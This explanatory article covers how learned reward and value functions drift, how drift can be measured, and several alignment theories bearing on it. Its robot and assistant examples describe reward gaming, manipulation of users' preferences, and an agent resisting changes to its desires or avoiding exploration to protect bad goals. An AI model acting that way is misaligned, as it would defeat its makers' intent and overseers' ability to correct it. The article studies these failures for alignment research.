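# Detecting drift in learned reward and value functions

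## Learned rewards, learned values and the rules that update them

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by letting it act, giving it a number called a reward, and adjusting it to collect more reward next time. In the classic setup, a programmer writes the reward as a formula before training starts, and it stays fixed. In many current systems, part of this is learned instead. Some train against a reward function that another learning process produced, and others plan with a learned estimate of what is worth doing. A fairly simple procedure keeps updating the learned function as new data comes in, and drift occurs when these updates move it away from what the designers wanted. Drift is hard to detect, partly because the learned function is usually a large neural network that nobody can simply read, and partly because what the designers wanted seldom exists in a form that anyone could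 check the network against.

### A robot and its owner

For example, the owner of a household robot might enter an approval score from −10 to +10 on a phone after each chore. The robot's makers want a home in good order, with nothing broken or lost, whether or not the owner is looking. This is the intended goal, which nobody has written in code. The score is the ground-truth reward, which is "true" only in the sense that training treats it as final. It can be a poor measure of the intended goal. An owner who sees a bare floor will probably enter a high score even if the robot has shoved everything into a cupboard.

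Human scores arrive slowly, so the makers may train a reward model, a learned function that takes a record of what the robot did and returns a score in the owner's place. Lambert's textbook on training language models this way, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), lists using a reward model first among the departures from standard reinforcement learning, where the reward is a fixed part of the environment.

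A value function estimates all the reward still to come. Standing in the hall with a full dustpan earns the robot nothing, but the situation has a high value because the bin is two metres away and the owner likes an empty dustpan. The policy is the part of the robot that picks the actions. Lambert points out that the training targets for a value function usually come from the current policy's behaviour and change when the policy changes. This matters for detecting drift because, if the robot gets better at carrying glasses, the value of "holding a tray of glasses" should go up even though the owner's tastes are the same.

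In practice the line between reward models and value functions can blur. Developers of language models often use a process reward model, which scores each step of a piece of reasoning instead of only the final answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that such a model can be either one, depending on its training labels. It is a reward model if the labels record whether the step is correct in itself, and a value model if they record how much the step should contribute to a right answer. Someone checking the network therefore can't tell from its name which of the two it is.

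### Learning from prediction errors

The best-known rule for updating a value function is temporal-difference learning, which Sutton introduced as a family of step-by-step procedures for learning to predict. Its simplest form, as Sutton and Barto give it in their textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning*, is

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

Here s is the situation the robot has just left, s′ is the one it has arrived in, and r is the reward it received on the way. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one. The learning rate α sets the fraction of that gap that the update closes.

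In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes describes an agent that has "10 points of desire" for a scenario but receives a reward of −5 when it happens. Suppose a robot has learned to expect 10 from rearranging the papers on its owner's desk, but the owner hates it and the reward is −5. Ignoring any later reward, the error is −5 − 10 = −15. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new estimate is 10 + 0.1 × (−15) = 8.5.

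So the plan still looks good after a clear rebuke. A second rebuke brings the estimate to 7.15, and it takes eleven to push it below zero. The updates are deliberately slow. In the textbook chapter's example, a driver expects the trip home from the motorway exit to take 15 minutes, but it takes 23 because of a slow truck. A learning rate of one half would add four minutes to the estimate, which Sutton and Barto think is probably too much, since the truck was likely bad luck. With such slow updates, an engineer who inspects the robot after the third rebuke finds a value that is badly wrong but moving in the right direction.

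Because the update also counts expected later reward, an estimate can rise after a negative reward. Suppose vacuuming annoys the owner, who immediately enters −5, but leads to a situation that the value function rates at 20. With γ at 0.9, the bracket becomes −5 + 18 − 10 = +3, and the estimate for vacuuming rises from 10 to 10.3. This is correct if the 20 is right, but if it's wrong, the update copies part of the mistake into an earlier situation. Sutton and Barto call updating one estimate from another "bootstrapping". It lets the robot learn before the final outcome is known, but the error that drives the updates is then partly a guess.

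### Crediting the wrong thing

The examples so far treated each situation as a single item with a single number. A real value function works from features, several of which are active at the same time. The Rescorla-Wagner rule, a model of animal conditioning, covers this case. In the version taught in *Lecture 9* of a theoretical neuroscience course (Braun, 2020), the prediction is the sum of the weights of all the active features, and the same error, reward minus prediction, changes each of those weights.

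In a simple example, the robot has two features, "room clean" and "owner smiles", each with a weight of 0. It cleans the room, and the owner smiles and enters a reward of 10. The robot predicted 0, so the error is 10, and at a learning rate of 0.1 each weight rises by 1. Next time the prediction is 2 and the error is 8, so each weight rises to 1.8. If the two features always occur together, the weights settle at 5 each, where the error is zero and learning stops. Half of the credit has then gone to the smile. A plan that makes the owner smile without cleaning the room, such as telling a joke, has a predicted value of 5, although the owner has never rewarded such a plan.

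Any pair of weights that adds up to 10 would fit the same history, and which pair the robot ends up with depends on where it started. Suppose it spent its first month fetching drinks, which raised the weight of "owner smiles" to 10. When it starts cleaning, the smile alone predicts the full score, so there is no error and "room clean" stays at 0 permanently. Psychologists call this effect blocking. Byrnes calls his version "Finders Keepers", because the first desire that predicts a reward well persists, leaving the update process nothing to correct. The robot will keep cleaning, but only as a way to get smiles, and it will stop once it finds an easier way to get them.

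Experience in which the two features occur separately corrects the mistake. If the owner is sometimes away and enters 10 from the office after looking at a photograph of the room, "room clean" occurs without the smile. With enough episodes both with and without the smile, the weights move to 10 for "room clean" and 0 for the smile. However, nothing in the rule makes the agent seek out such episodes.

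The problem is easy to see with two labelled features, but Byrnes expects it to persist in far richer systems. In *My AGI Threat Model* he retells a story about the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date, took them for love, and later found that she was coming down with flu. He also points out that "negative reward for lying" and "negative reward for getting caught lying" can both fit the same record of past rewards. They differ only when the agent could lie without getting caught.

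### Retraining on comparisons

Another common update rule needs no scores at all, only choices. The owner watches two recordings of the robot at work and picks the better one. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing learned models of the world with human feedback, states the usual formula for comparing two stretches of behaviour, which goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two recordings, then

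P(owner prefers A) = exp r(A) / [ exp r(A) + exp r(B) ] = 1 / [ 1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))) ]

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of that probability. Suppose the model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. If the owner picks A, the penalty is 0.31 and the update widens the gap a little. If the owner picks B, the penalty is 1.31 and the update pushes the scores in the other direction about 2.7 times as strongly. This is also learning from prediction errors, but the model is predicting choices rather than rewards.

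The formula uses only the difference between the scores. As Liu and colleagues note, the training objective constrains relative rewards but not their absolute level, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change the fit. Two versions of a reward model can therefore produce very different scores but lead to the same choices. The credit problem also applies here. If the tidier room is always the one with the smiling owner in it, the model cannot learn which of the two mattered from any number of these comparisons.

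Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train a language model against a reward model. People compare pairs of outputs, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and then they train the policy to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Developers can repeat the process by collecting fresh comparisons on the new policy's outputs and retraining the reward model on them. Lambert describes an early recipe, OpenAI's InstructGPT, that used one reward model and one round of reinforcement learning. Meta documented five rounds for Llama 2, and Lambert writes that by 2026 leading models go through many. Research on the effects of this repetition has lagged behind, and *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found no earlier systematic study of them.

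Developers rarely let the policy chase the reward model's score without a brake. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) gives the usual objective in one line: find the policy π that maximises

average r(x, y) − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where x is the request, y the policy's response, and π_ref a reference policy, typically the model as it was before this stage of training. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how much likelier the policy makes a response than the reference does. It is zero when the two behave identically, and β sets the price of moving away.

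Suppose the robot's reference policy clears the floor by putting things on their shelves half of the time and shoving them into the cupboard the other half. The reward model, which has learned to reward bare floors, scores the shelves at 2 and the cupboard at 3. With β at 1, the best policy under the objective uses the cupboard 73% of the time. With β at 0.1, it uses the cupboard almost always. The KL penalty therefore limits the damage from a faulty reward model, but it measures distance from the reference policy, not progress toward the intended goal. If the cupboard had deserved the higher score, the same penalty would have held back an improvement by the same amount.

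The damage from optimising a learned reward is hard to measure with real people, because researchers would have to ask them about every new output. Experimenters often use a gold reward instead. In the setup that *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes, a large reward model replaces the human. Researchers train a smaller reward model on the large model's comparisons, then train a policy against the smaller model while tracking the gold score. Typically both scores rise at first, but later the gold score starts to fall while the smaller model's score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimisation. The gold model is usually much bigger than the one it trains, to imitate the fact that human preferences are too complicated for a finite network to capture. It is still a network, though, and its mistakes may not resemble those of a tired or hurried person.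 Such an experiment measures the gap to a known function exactly, but researchers have to assume that the result applies to human judgement.

### An agent whose desires something else edits

Byrnes covers all these cases by imagining an agent that starts with no desires and makes plans to satisfy whatever desires it has. A separate process attached to the agent, which he calls a "demon", has access to the reward signal and to the agent's own estimate of how well it is satisfying its desires. Whenever the two disagree, the demon edits the desires to bring the two closer. In reinforcement learning terms, the desires are the value function and the reward model together, and the demon is the update rule.

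The editing process has no model of the world, of what determines the reward, or of what any of the desires mean, so it works by rules of thumb. Byrnes suggests that one such rule is to adjust the desirability of whatever the agent is thinking about when the discrepancy appears. In the example of the robot with the smile, no part of the update rule could represent the thought that the owner cares about the room.

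The agent can make its own desires more consistent, for example by imagining a plan, noticing that its value function and reward model disagree about it, and changing one to match the other. But according to Byrnes, only the editing process can systematically shift desires towards particular things in the world, so an agent's desires can be consistent with each other and still be directed at the wrong things. A change in behaviour also doesn't have to mean a change in desires. In a later post, *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes separates the learning that updates beliefs from the learning that updates desires. A robot that finds out the vase is an heirloom will start walking around it even though its desires haven't changed.

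Byrnes doesn't recommend building an agent like this. He calls the setup "awful", partly because he finds it hard to see how anyone could be sure that the editing process was working, or know how much progress it had made. The rules of thumb are imperfect, so running the process for a long time doesn't guarantee that it has worked, and the desires eventually turn into "some horribly complicated mess" that nobody can check by looking. He thinks people may build such agents anyway, because a system that learns its own model of the world ends up with a mass of unlabelled concepts, and its goals have to attach to those concepts somehow.

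Byrnes offers no experiment or measurement for this short argument. Both premises seem plausible, and the robot illustrates the first. But the conclusion also requires that there be no way to check the desires from outside without reading them, and one possible check uses the prediction errors already in the update rule. Engineers could log these errors, and if they shrink over the months, the process has made some progress in predicting reward. However, as long as the smile and the clean room keep occurring together, engineers can't use the log to distinguish a robot with weights of 10 and 0 from one with weights of 5 and 5. Prediction errors measure progress only on situations the robot has met. Byrnes's worry still applies to situations it hasn't met, and how serious it is depends on how many of those there will be and whether somebody can stage them in advance.

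### What to compare a learned function with

Suppose the robot's makers save a copy of its value function every night. They can check the latest copy against the ground-truth reward, the intended goal, or an earlier copy.

Comparing the value function with the ground-truth reward means checking whether its predicted values match the discounted sum of the approval scores that follow. The check uses the sum because a value function that matched the reward at each single moment would be wrong. *My AGI Threat Model* points out that the two functions accept different inputs, which also limits how far they can match. The owner's phone delivers a score when the owner taps it, while the value function assigns a value to any concept in the robot's model of the world, including "the owner has moved abroad", for which no score will ever arrive.

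Even a perfect match with the scores would leave the cupboard full of clutter. The makers care most about whether the robot serves the intended goal, but this is what they are least able to check, because they have no function that represents that goal to compare against. Instead, they have to use substitutes, such as a careful inspection of a few rooms or, in an experiment, a gold reward. Byrnes expects the reward to depart from what people want and the value function to depart from the reward.

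Comparing tonight's copy of the value function with last month's takes little effort, because it doesn't require the owner or any scores, and the makers can run it on any situation they can describe to the robot. But it measures only how much the function changed, not whether it got better or worse. For example, when the owner began sending scores from the office and the robot's weights moved from 5 and 5 to 10 and 0, the value function changed a great deal, and all of the change was an improvement.

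## What counts as drift

Comparing copies of a robot's value function from two different nights shows how much it has changed. Whether the change counts as drift also depends on whether it is towards or away from the intended goal. To judge the direction, someone has to specify the goal, choose test situations, and score the plans that each copy recommends.

Let G(s, a) be the score that the intended goal gives to plan a in situation s. Nobody has this function in practice, but it states what a good check should approximate. Let a_f(s) be the plan that a learned function f rates highest in s. The regret of f is the amount of G lost by taking that plan instead of the best one:

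regret(f) = average over the test situations of [ highest G(s, a) − G(s, a_f(s)) ]

A function has drifted between update m and update n if regret(f_n) is greater than regret(f_m) when both are calculated with the same G, the same situations and the same facts about those situations.

Suppose toys cover the hall floor, and the robot can put them on the shelves, shove them into the cupboard or leave them where they are. Under the intended goal, these plans are worth 10, 2 and 0. The March copy of the value function rates them 8, 4 and 0, so it recommends the shelves and its regret is 0. The June copy rates them 8, 9 and 0, so it recommends the cupboard. Its regret is 10 − 2 = 8, so the function has drifted.

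A robot that preferred the cupboard on its first day and still does hasn't drifted, although its owner is no better off. The result also depends on the test situations. The June copy would have a regret of 0 if none of the test rooms had a cupboard. Regret depends only on the top-rated plan, so the test should include rooms where the shelves are full to show the makers the robot's second choice.

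### Changes that resemble drift

Suppose the April copy rates the three plans 116, 108 and 100, which are the March numbers doubled, plus 100. The robot still chooses the shelves and regret is still 0, despite the large change in the ratings. Subtler changes of form can be just as harmless, and a formal test can detect many of them.

Suppose the makers notice the problem in June and retrain the robot until its ratings are back at 8, 4 and 0. The cupboard's rating falls by 5, as much as it rose between March and June. Any measure of the distance between two copies gives the same result for the drift and the correction, so telling them apart requires some knowledge of G.

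A changed belief can also produce the June behaviour. In May a visitor tells the robot that a shelf bracket is loose. The robot now thinks the shelf has an even chance of collapsing, and it rates a heap of broken toys at −10. The shelves are therefore worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (−10) = −1, so it uses the cupboard. Its desires are the same as before. The makers can check this by giving both copies the same facts. If the March copy also picks the cupboard when told about the bracket, the desires haven't changed.

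This check only works if the makers can change what the robot believes without changing what it wants. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes expects brain-like systems to keep beliefs and desires in two separate learned structures, neither readable. He adds that John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, expects one larger structure that contains both implicitly. If Wentworth is right, the check will be much harder. Even an ordinary value function mixes beliefs and desires to some extent, because the value of a situation depends on what usually follows it.

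A policy can get worse while the reward model stays the same. In the earlier KL penalty example, a weaker penalty led the robot to use the cupboard almost every time, but the reward model had the same flaw throughout. Engineers who mistook this for drift would search the reward model's recent updates for a cause and find nothing. Desires can also exist or change without affecting behaviour. Byrnes gives the example of his wish to visit Paris, which he has never acted on.

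The intended goal can also change. Suppose the owner takes up model-making and wants half-built ships to stay on the hall floor. The March copy now recommends the wrong plan, even though it hasn't changed. This isn't drift, because the definition requires the same G on both sides. The right repair depends on which has happened. Fresh approval scores will bring an outdated function up to date, but if a function has drifted, the approval scores may have caused the drift.

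### Why more updating can make things worse

The robot can end up with its June ratings even when the update rule works correctly, and Byrnes argues that ordinary updating tends to produce this result.

Byrnes's first premise is that the update rule pulls desires towards the ground-truth reward, so the longer it runs, the better the two match. His second premise is that the reward contains errors that a system can exploit. If human feedback is part of the reward, for example, a system could get a higher score by kidnapping people's families to force those people to approve. Byrnes invites readers to write down any reward code for supporting human well-being, and offers to explain how a system could game it. He concludes that, other things equal, more updating makes the system's desires fit the reward better and eventually fit the designers' intentions worse.

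Suppose the owner enters 8 when the robot puts the toys on the shelves, because a few are still out when she gets home, and 10 when it uses the cupboard, because the floor is bare. In March the robot's value for the cupboard is still only 4, but it tries the cupboard now and then. With a learning rate of 0.1, the cupboard's value overtakes that of the shelves on the eleventh try and reaches about 9 on the seventeenth. Over those evenings the prediction error for the cupboard falls from 6 to 1, so a log of prediction errors would show steady progress even though regret rises from 0 to 8.

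The first premise needs qualifying because updates improve the match only in situations the agent experiences or imagines. If the robot never tries the cupboard, its value stays at 4. Similarly, Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, and he calls the general strategy "deliberate incomplete exploration". An agent could use it to protect good desires or to keep bad ones from being corrected.

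The second premise rests on a challenge to the reader rather than a proof. Most rewards almost certainly contain some error, but the argument is worrying only if those errors do serious damage, and one would naturally expect a slightly wrong reward to do only slight harm.

### Mistaking means for ends

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that this expectation can fail badly. In their first example, an AI assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, in which case the assistant should cook them more often, or she may prefer ice cream but want to be healthy, in which case it should look for healthier ice cream. In the second case vegetables are only a means, and crediting them directly in the learned reward confuses her reward with her value function, which includes the benefits she expects later.

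The paper measures the confusion with a number β between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the price of the KL penalty). Leaving aside changes of scale, the learned reward is

r̂ = (1 − β) r + β V*

where r is the true reward and V* is the value of each state under the best policy. At β = 0 there is no confusion, and at β = 1 the system treats value as if it were reward.

The central example has three states. The common state gives a reward of 0 and takes a long time to leave. It leads to an instrumental state, which gives a reward of -1 per step and where the agent can stay or move on to the terminal goal. The terminal goal gives a large reward M and sends the agent back to the start.

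Suppose M is 100 and leaving the common state takes 1,000 steps on average. A full round takes about 1,002 steps and earns 99, or roughly 0.1 per step. Now suppose the learned reward is correct everywhere except in the instrumental state, where it is 5 instead of −1. By staying there, the agent collects a learned reward of 5 per step, far more than the rounds give. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst any policy can do in this environment. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any fixed degree of confusion, the same thing happens once M is large enough and the common state slow enough to leave.

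Rewarding progress is harmless if the agent gets a bonus for each gain in value and an equal penalty for each loss, because the two cancel out over a full round. But if the reward equals the value itself, the agent can collect it at every step by standing still.

The confusion can come from the usual way of training a reward model on comparisons. Marklund and colleagues assume that people judge a short stretch of behaviour partly by where it leads, but the training formula models them as adding up only the rewards within it. If the comparisons are between single moves from the same state, and together they link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals V* plus a constant. A reward model that began close to the true reward would drift away from it as these comparisons came in, even as it got better at predicting people's choices.

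The proof of severe failure covers only the three-state example, and the paper acknowledges that real learned rewards are unlikely to fit its strict definition of confusion. It predicts problems where high-reward states are hard to revisit and the agent can easily linger in states with high value but poor reward. For example, in 2018 Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there, apparently because the learned reward gave it credit for being close to the key. The paper also gives the hypothetical example of an AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. If its learned reward credits each short period in which a patient resists a compulsion, the therapist might keep bringing about such periods without ever curing anyone, since a cured patient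 stops coming.

### Stopping the updates

If too much updating causes the damage, the makers could eventually set the learning rate for desires to zero and let the robot keep learning facts. In the toys example, this would work if they did it before the eleventh try with the cupboard. Statisticians use the same idea, called early stopping, when a model has learned the real pattern in its data and is about to start fitting the noise.

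Byrnes doubts that early stopping carries over to goals. It helps when the system learns the right thing first, which usually requires the right thing to be simpler than the alternatives, and he sees no reason to expect that of goals. "Don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading" both require a model of what the other person believes, so neither is obviously simpler. He is fairly sure that a system would learn the second one first, because getting caught immediately and visibly annoys people. Stopping early would then preserve a bad goal. The robot that spent its first month fetching drinks has this problem, since it learned to value the owner's smile before it ever cleaned a room.

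He has more hope for methods that block some updates and allow others. He models this on human compassion, which he thinks people learn from experiences in which other people are physically present. When nobody is there, the learning rate for this part of the reward drops to zero, but people still react based on what they have already learned. That would explain why most people don't gradually learn to betray absent friends whenever it benefits them. He presents this as a simplified hypothesis about the brain, and nobody has yet turned it into a tested method for machines.

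Limiting the updates also creates problems, and Byrnes regards path dependence as the smaller one. If updating runs to the end, people can at least study the reward function and ask what would score highly. If it stops earlier, the surviving desires depend on which ones the agent picked up first, and therefore on the training environment and perhaps even on the random seed. This matters especially if the agent itself stops the updates. Byrnes expects capable agents to resist changes to their desires by default, as someone leading a disarmament campaign would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is. Nearly identical nightly copies could therefore come from a robot that has settled on a good goal or from one that is protecting a bad one.

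### Concepts that shift under a fixed desire

Byrnes is more worried that a desire attaches to a concept, and concepts change as an agent learns. Suppose the makers freeze the robot's desire for a "tidy home". Later it learns about self-storage and realises it could move everything the owner has to a warehouse across town. The floors would be bare and nothing would be broken or lost. This plan perfectly fits some of what the robot associates with tidiness but doesn't fit other parts at all, and the robot has never had feedback that settles which parts count.

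If the robot decides that the warehouse is tidy, the weight on "tidy home" stays the same in every nightly copy, but regret goes up. By the definition above this is drift, even though the makers had switched off every update to its desires. Unlike in the loose bracket case, the two copies would disagree about the warehouse even if they had the same facts about it. To catch this, the makers need to test the robot on concrete descriptions of outcomes rather than ask how much it values tidiness.

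Byrnes suggests that a person in an unfamiliar case would keep thinking about it and consulting their social instincts until they reached some view. An AI without such instincts might form a preference more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace its old concept with new ones it doesn't care about either way. He thinks people underestimate the problem because words such as "flourishing" are partly synonyms for "good". People consult their own moral reactions when they ask whether a strange future counts as human flourishing, so the concept seems to extend to new cases very well, but the AI has the concept without those reactions.

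The first commenter beneath the post disputes this, arguing that Claude Opus, a language model, can already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions from human writing and from later training on written principles. The commenter also thinks much of the morality that matters here comes from culture and argument, because for most of history people lived alongside slaves and saw nothing wrong with it, whatever their instincts. Another commenter guesses that after a day's reflection Byrnes would agree with Claude 4 Opus more than with most humans.

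Byrnes had already answered part of this in a footnote, where he said that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so a language model that copes with a strange scenario may not be far from its training data. In his reply he accepted that he might have been thinking about the apparent ease of extrapolation "kinda wrong", and said that today's language models are basically fine, mostly because they learn by imitating people. He expects later systems to depend much less on imitation and more on reinforcement learning. This narrows the disagreement a good deal, since the commenters have some evidence about systems trained largely on human text, while Byrnes is making a prediction about systems that aren't. Neither side measures how well moral concepts hold up in truly new conditions, and the first commenter doubts that humans do well there either.

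### Goals that the agent works out for itself

*Value Formation*, by Thane Ruthenis, gives a rival account of how goals form. Ruthenis does not rely on a process outside the agent that edits its desires, as Byrnes does. In this account, training first builds many heuristics, each of which triggers certain actions in certain situations, and later adds a general-purpose search that can plan towards any target. The search has no direct access to the heuristics, so it infers the apparent purpose of each from when it fires, and treats these purposes as rough versions of the agent's goals. It then combines them into fewer, more abstract goals, a step that Ruthenis calls value compilation.

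In Ruthenis's model, an agent's values can change while it is thinking, without any training update. For example, a man who grew up loving expensive cars and silk pillows might conclude on reflection that he really values high status. He would then happily swap the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne, which would have made no sense to him as a child. Similarly, a robot that had learned to like shelved books and folded towels might conclude that it values order, and then trade both for an empty house. Its makers could not detect this change by comparing its weights every night, because the weights would be the same.

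Ruthenis also addresses the problem of shifting concepts, suggesting that when a concept turns out to refer to nothing, the agent can go back to the simpler desires from which it built the goal and recombine them. Someone who loses their faith may find that they had wanted a community or a higher purpose, and look for these elsewhere. This is more orderly than the outcomes Byrnes lists, but the designers may not like the new goal.

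Order matters in both accounts. In one of Ruthenis's examples, a person enjoys looking at pictures of spiders and reading about them, and concludes that they like spiders. They then move to a country full of spiders and discover that they're afraid of them. They may decide that they like spiders from a distance, or suppress the fear. If they had experienced all three reactions at the start, they might have decided that they find spiders interesting but unpleasant.

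However, the two accounts differ about what happens when training stops. Byrnes thinks the outcome then depends more on history. Ruthenis suggests it may depend less in a system with frozen weights, because the original heuristics remain available and the agent can undo a bad combination and try again. An experiment could in principle test this by training several copies in different orders, freezing them, and checking whether their goals become more alike as they reflect.

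No such experiment supports *Value Formation* so far, and a commenter questions several steps of its argument at length. The commenter finds the reasoning about what training would select for "sketchy" and doesn't see why the heuristics should lose control to the search. Ordinary human goals, such as going home or making people happy, already seem to work across many settings without being merged into one. These objections weaken the claim that agents end up with a single abstract goal more than they weaken the more modest claim that an agent's reasoning about its goals can change what it pursues.

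### When people's own preferences change

So far G has stayed fixed, but people change their minds, and an AI system can be the reason. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes another Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant was trained to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. She ends up content, but her earlier self would be horrified.

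The paper extends the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning by letting the person's reward function change over time, partly in response to what the AI does. A designer then has to decide which version of the person should judge each moment. The paper compares eight standards, including these four:

| Standard | Who judges each moment | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can lock in old preferences, and may still give the AI a reason to change the person |
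| Final reward | The person at the end | Any manipulation pays if the person approves afterwards |
| Real-time reward | The person at that moment | It can pay to turn someone into a person who is easier to please |
| Privileged reward | A version that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it may still move the person away from it |

In the paper's main example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first exposure −100 because he doesn't want it, but it makes him a believer, and he scores each later one +100. Under real-time reward, the AI's total becomes positive at the third exposure. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks resemble real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at the time. They compare the usual form of RLHF to final reward, because people judge a response after reading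 it, when it may have already flattered or misled them.

Initial reward looks safer because the AI gains nothing by changing the preferences it is judged by. But if Bob already believes in conspiracies when the designers learn his preferences, the AI will keep him that way, and will draw him back if he loses interest. Retraining the reward model from time to time may not help, because a Bob who still believes will ask for more. Initial reward can also lead the AI to change people. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition will encourage him to become one, and he will then hate it. The same thing can happen under privileged reward if the designers treat the ambitious Derek's preferences as the correct ones.

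The other four standards are more cautious. One judges the AI's behavior by the preferences people would have had without the AI, another forbids the AI from changing how preferences evolve, and a third has it look only one step ahead. The last allows only policies that every possible version of the person rates at least as highly as doing nothing. The paper concludes that all eight standards either allow influence that people wouldn't want or are so restrictive that the AI often cannot act.

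Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think the last standard gives up too much. They regard some influence on preferences as unavoidable and would limit the kind a system may have. Their proposed limits include how much conflict the influence creates between a person's immediate wants and long-term values, and how much the person would object to the whole course of events when looking back from the end. Taken alone, the second limit has the same weakness as final reward, because a successfully manipulated person would not object. It therefore depends on their further requirement that systems stay within bounds on manipulation. Byrnes doubts that anyone has defined those bounds. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), he writes that it is very hard to find a principled difference between advising someone and manipulating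 them.

A regret figure for the household robot must therefore specify the date of the preferences it uses. Suppose that after months of bare floors the owner comes to like the cupboard, and would now give it 10 and the shelves 2. The June copy of the value function has a regret of 8 by her March preferences and 0 by her present ones. Whether the robot has drifted or kept up with its owner depends on which preferences the makers use. If they only ask what she wants today, they can't find out whether the robot changed her mind.

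## Measuring the distance between two versions of a reward function

Regret is slow to calculate because somebody has to score plans against the intended goal. The makers of the household robot might want a faster check that runs every night and gives a single number for how far the latest reward model is from an earlier copy. It is hard to find a number that depends only on the decisions the two copies lead to.

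Subtracting one version's network weights from the other's doesn't measure how far apart the two reward functions are. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function, and a small change to one influential weight can alter every score.

Developers could train a new policy on each version of the reward function and compare how the policies behave. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method and identify several problems with it. It takes a lot of computation, and if a policy does badly, it's unclear whether the reward or the training is at fault. A good result may also hold only in the test environment. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the reward model has learned to prefer A, then C, then B. An agent trained on that model still chooses A, so the test doesn't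 reveal the error. If A is later unavailable, the agent will choose C, which the user likes least.

### Scores that change without changing any decision

Comparing the scores directly fails too, because two reward functions can disagree about almost every score and still recommend the same behaviour. Let Φ, the potential, assign a number to each situation. Given a reward R, a positive number λ and the discount factor γ, define a new reward

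R′(s, a, s′) = λR(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the situation before the action a, and s′ is the one after it. Gleave and colleagues call R and R′ equivalent. Multiplying by λ scales the total for every plan equally. The other two terms are potential shaping, and they nearly cancel over time because the bonus for arriving in a state is subtracted when the agent leaves. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. The first term shrinks toward zero as T grows, and the second is the same for every plan that begins in s₀. The harmless way of rewarding progress that Marklund and colleagues describe is potential shaping with each state's value as its potential.

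Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping is the only addition to a reward function that always preserves the optimal policies. With any other added term, there is some reward function and some environment for which none of the original optimal policies remain optimal.

Suppose the toys can be on the floor, on the shelves or in the cupboard, and at each step the robot moves them or leaves them in place. The original reward gives 1 for every step that ends with the toys on the shelves. The shaped copy doubles the original and adds shaping with potentials of 0 for the floor, 10 for the shelves and 20 for the cupboard. The altered copy changes one number. The discount factor is 0.9.

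| Move | Original | Shaped copy | Altered copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor → floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Floor → shelves | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Floor → cupboard | 0 | 18 | 4 |
| Shelves → floor | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Shelves → shelves | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shelves → cupboard | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Cupboard → floor | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| Cupboard → shelves | 1 | −9 | 1 |
| Cupboard → cupboard | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Someone comparing raw scores would suspect the wrong copy. The shaped copy differs from the original on seven of the nine moves, and the correlation between the two columns is only 0.09. When the toys are on the floor, it gives its highest score, 18, to putting them in the cupboard. But the robot then loses 2 at every step it leaves them there, so the discounted total is 18 − 18 = 0. Putting them on the shelves earns 11 and then 1 per step, for a discounted total of 20. The original gives these two plans 0 and 10, so the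 shaped copy doubles both totals.

The altered copy leads to a much worse policy. A robot that follows this policy repeatedly shoves the toys into the cupboard and tips them out on the floor, earning 4 at every second step. When the toys start on the floor, this loop is worth about 21, compared with 10 for shelving them once and leaving them. The robot will also take toys off the shelves to start the loop. The loop earns nothing under the original reward, so the regret starting from the floor is 10, the most that any policy can lose.

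### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues designed a measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), that gives equivalent rewards a distance of zero. It first converts each reward to a standard form, a step called canonicalising:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

E stands for an average over the capital letters, which are random situations and actions that the tester draws independently from fixed distributions. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving s and adds the discounted average for leaving s′. Shaping changes these averages exactly enough to cancel its effect on the score. The last term removes any constant.

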